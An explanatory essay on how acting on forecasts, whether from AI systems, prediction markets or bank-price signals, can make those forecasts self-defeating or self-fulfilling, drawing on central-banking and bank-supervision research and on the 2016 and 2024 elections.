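A forecaster can build credibility more easily when it can answer many similar questions. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says that within 24 hours of Claude Fable's release, the company could measure how well it forecasts, while others had to wait weeks or months. FutureSearch used its own benchmark, so outsiders have less reason to trust the result than a public tournament's. Even a long record of forecasting monthly inflation does not show whether a system is right about a war.

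Most everyday decisions already belong to someone who has the authority to make them and would bear the loss, like the Indian farmers who received monsoon forecasts. Cheap forecasts help most in such cases, where only a forecast was missing. They don't give anyone new authority, and they do little for a minister who ignores probabilities.

Even people who could act on a free answer may not ask for it. Alexander notes that smart, technically skilled people post claims every day that they could disprove in a moment by asking a chatbot, even one they build or invest in. He therefore doubts that AI forecasters will change public debate quickly, though he thinks many years of very good forecasts might get people into the habit of relying on them.

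### Warnings that make themselves false

A forecast that people act on can change the event and make the forecaster look wrong. Suppose an AI correctly warns that each of 100 dams has a 70% chance of failing if nobody repairs it. Engineers repair 50, and none of those fail. Of the other 50, 35 fail. Only 35 of the 100 dams have failed, so the AI looks badly overconfident. If the engineers had repaired none of them, about 70 would have failed and the AI would have looked well calibrated.

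Sometimes no forecast can be right once officials react to it. Suppose an epidemic has a 40% chance of spreading if nobody acts, officials act whenever the forecast is above 10%, and their action always works. If the forecast is 40%, officials act and the true chance is zero. If it is 5%, they do nothing and the true chance is 40%. The only consistent forecast is 10%, where officials are indifferent, and it is correct only if they act three times in four. If the chance of spreading without action were 80%, the consistent forecast would still be 10%, with officials acting seven times in eight. Officials therefore couldn't learn from an accurate forecast how likely the epidemic was to spread if they did nothing.

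An AI trained only to predict what actually happens would also learn to predict how officials respond, so its warnings would become weaker as officials became better at acting on them. Officials can avoid this by asking how likely the event is if they do nothing. An AI can answer that question, but as with other conditional forecasts, the cases where nobody acts are a biased sample for checking the answer.

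Central banks face the same problem with inflation. Suppose a central bank promises to change interest rates by whatever is needed to keep private forecasts of inflation at 2%. Forecasters who believe the promise will predict 2% however strong the pressure on prices is, so the bank cannot tell from the forecasts how far to move rates. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that a strict policy of this kind typically rules out any equilibrium in which people's expectations are rational. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

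### Officials who act on market prices

Bank supervisors watch the prices of banks' shares and bonds for signs of trouble. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Postcrisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision*, these prices are useful because investors have money at stake, prices change by the minute, and neither banks nor supervisors set them, so they provide independent information.

Prices lose some of that independence if supervisors act on them. Suppose supervisors want to rescue any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 20 to the value of the shares. Traders know the true condition of two banks, Northern and Southern. Northern is sound, and its shares trade at their value of 60. Southern is in trouble, and its shares would be worth only 40 without help, but traders expect a rescue, so they also pay 60.

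The supervisors see the same price for both banks and can't tell which one needs help. If they rescue neither, Southern's shares are worth 40 and the price of 60 was wrong. If traders foresee this and the price drops to 40, the supervisors see that Southern is in trouble and rescue it, so the shares are worth 60. No price for Southern is right unless the supervisors have information beyond the price.

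Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) worked out how much supervisors need to know in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. In this example, the two possible values are 40 and 60. If the supervisors' own estimate is always off by less than 10, they can tell the banks apart, and the price then adds precision. If it can be off by 15, an estimate of 50 fits both banks. The estimate's margin of error therefore has to be less than half of what a rescue adds. When it is much larger, the model has no stable price, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading. When it is close to the limit, supervisors may rescue too many banks if they watch share prices, or too few if they watch bond prices.

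Some evidence suggests that bank prices behave this way. Bond and colleagues cite DeYoung and others (2001), who found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose when examiners gave those banks unexpectedly poor ratings, presumably because investors expected the regulator to step in. Bond and colleagues also cite studies that found only a weak link between banks' riskiness and the price of their debt when government support was more likely. Company boards have a similar problem, because a middling share price may mean that the chief executive is adequate, or that investors think the chief executive is bad but expect the board to replace them.

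Bond and colleagues suggest that supervisors watch share and bond prices together, or publish their own estimate so that traders take it into account. Both remedies help only if the supervisors' estimate is already fairly good. Supervisors could also create a contract that pays out if they rescue the bank. In the example, both banks' shares trade at 60, but the contract's price would be high for Southern and low for Northern, so supervisors could tell them apart.

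An AI forecaster that worked from the bank's accounts and loans could give supervisors their own source of information at little cost. One that relied on the share price, as many AI forecasters rely on market prices, would be much less useful to them, even if it scored well, because its forecasts would reflect the traders' assumption that a rescue was coming.

### Prices that steer events

A public price can also change an event by influencing people with no official role in it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a prediction market price shows people what others expect, as well as how likely the event is. Donors may abandon a candidate whose price falls, journalists may describe the campaign as failing, and the candidate's real chances may then fall too.

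The main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket put the chance that he would withdraw at about 19% before the debate on 27 June and about 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko thinks donors and party leaders came to use this number in judging his position. But they had also watched the debate, so the price may have had no effect of its own.

Nechepurenko expects a price to have most influence when a move lasts, when many traders take part in it and when no other signal, such as polling, contradicts it. Polymarket's price for Donald Trump winning jumped by 11 cents after the debate, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it had started. A jump of the same size after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July lasted. The paper combines these features into a score meant to predict a price's influence. Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated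 the trading was, so the paper assumes a moderate level for every event. It also has no measure of influence to test the score against.

Publishing a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and forecasters gave Hillary Clinton an 84% to 90% chance of winning in mid-October that year. Supporters of the favourite may have stayed at home because they thought the result was safe, while the other side had a reason to turn out. Two surprising results don't show that this happened, and Nechepurenko concedes that nobody has measured how much public prices affect events in either direction.

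The paper adds that the most visible market may also be the least reliable. It cites Clinton and Huang, who found that 93% of PredictIt's contracts in the 2024 elections predicted the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But Crane and Strumpf found that PredictIt had worse Brier scores than both in the presidential race. The two studies cover different sets of contracts, and the share of correct predictions doesn't reflect how confident each price was, so neither study shows which market deserves more attention.

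The cost-loss rule shows where a public forecast is most likely to fulfil itself. Suppose an AI that millions of people use forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will fail. A depositor with savings above the insured limit could lose a large sum, and moving the money takes an hour. The depositor's threshold for moving it may be well below 1%, so leaving makes sense. If most large depositors reason the same way, the bank runs out of cash and fails, although it would probably have survived without the forecast. If supervisors see the forecast first and guarantee the deposits, depositors have no reason to leave and the chance of failure falls close to zero.

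Supervisors therefore have conflicting incentives. Publishing their own estimate would make bank prices easier to interpret, as Bond and colleagues suggest, but it could also start the run they are trying to prevent. An AI forecaster that anyone can consult for $8 takes away part of that choice, because depositors can ask it about the bank at any time.
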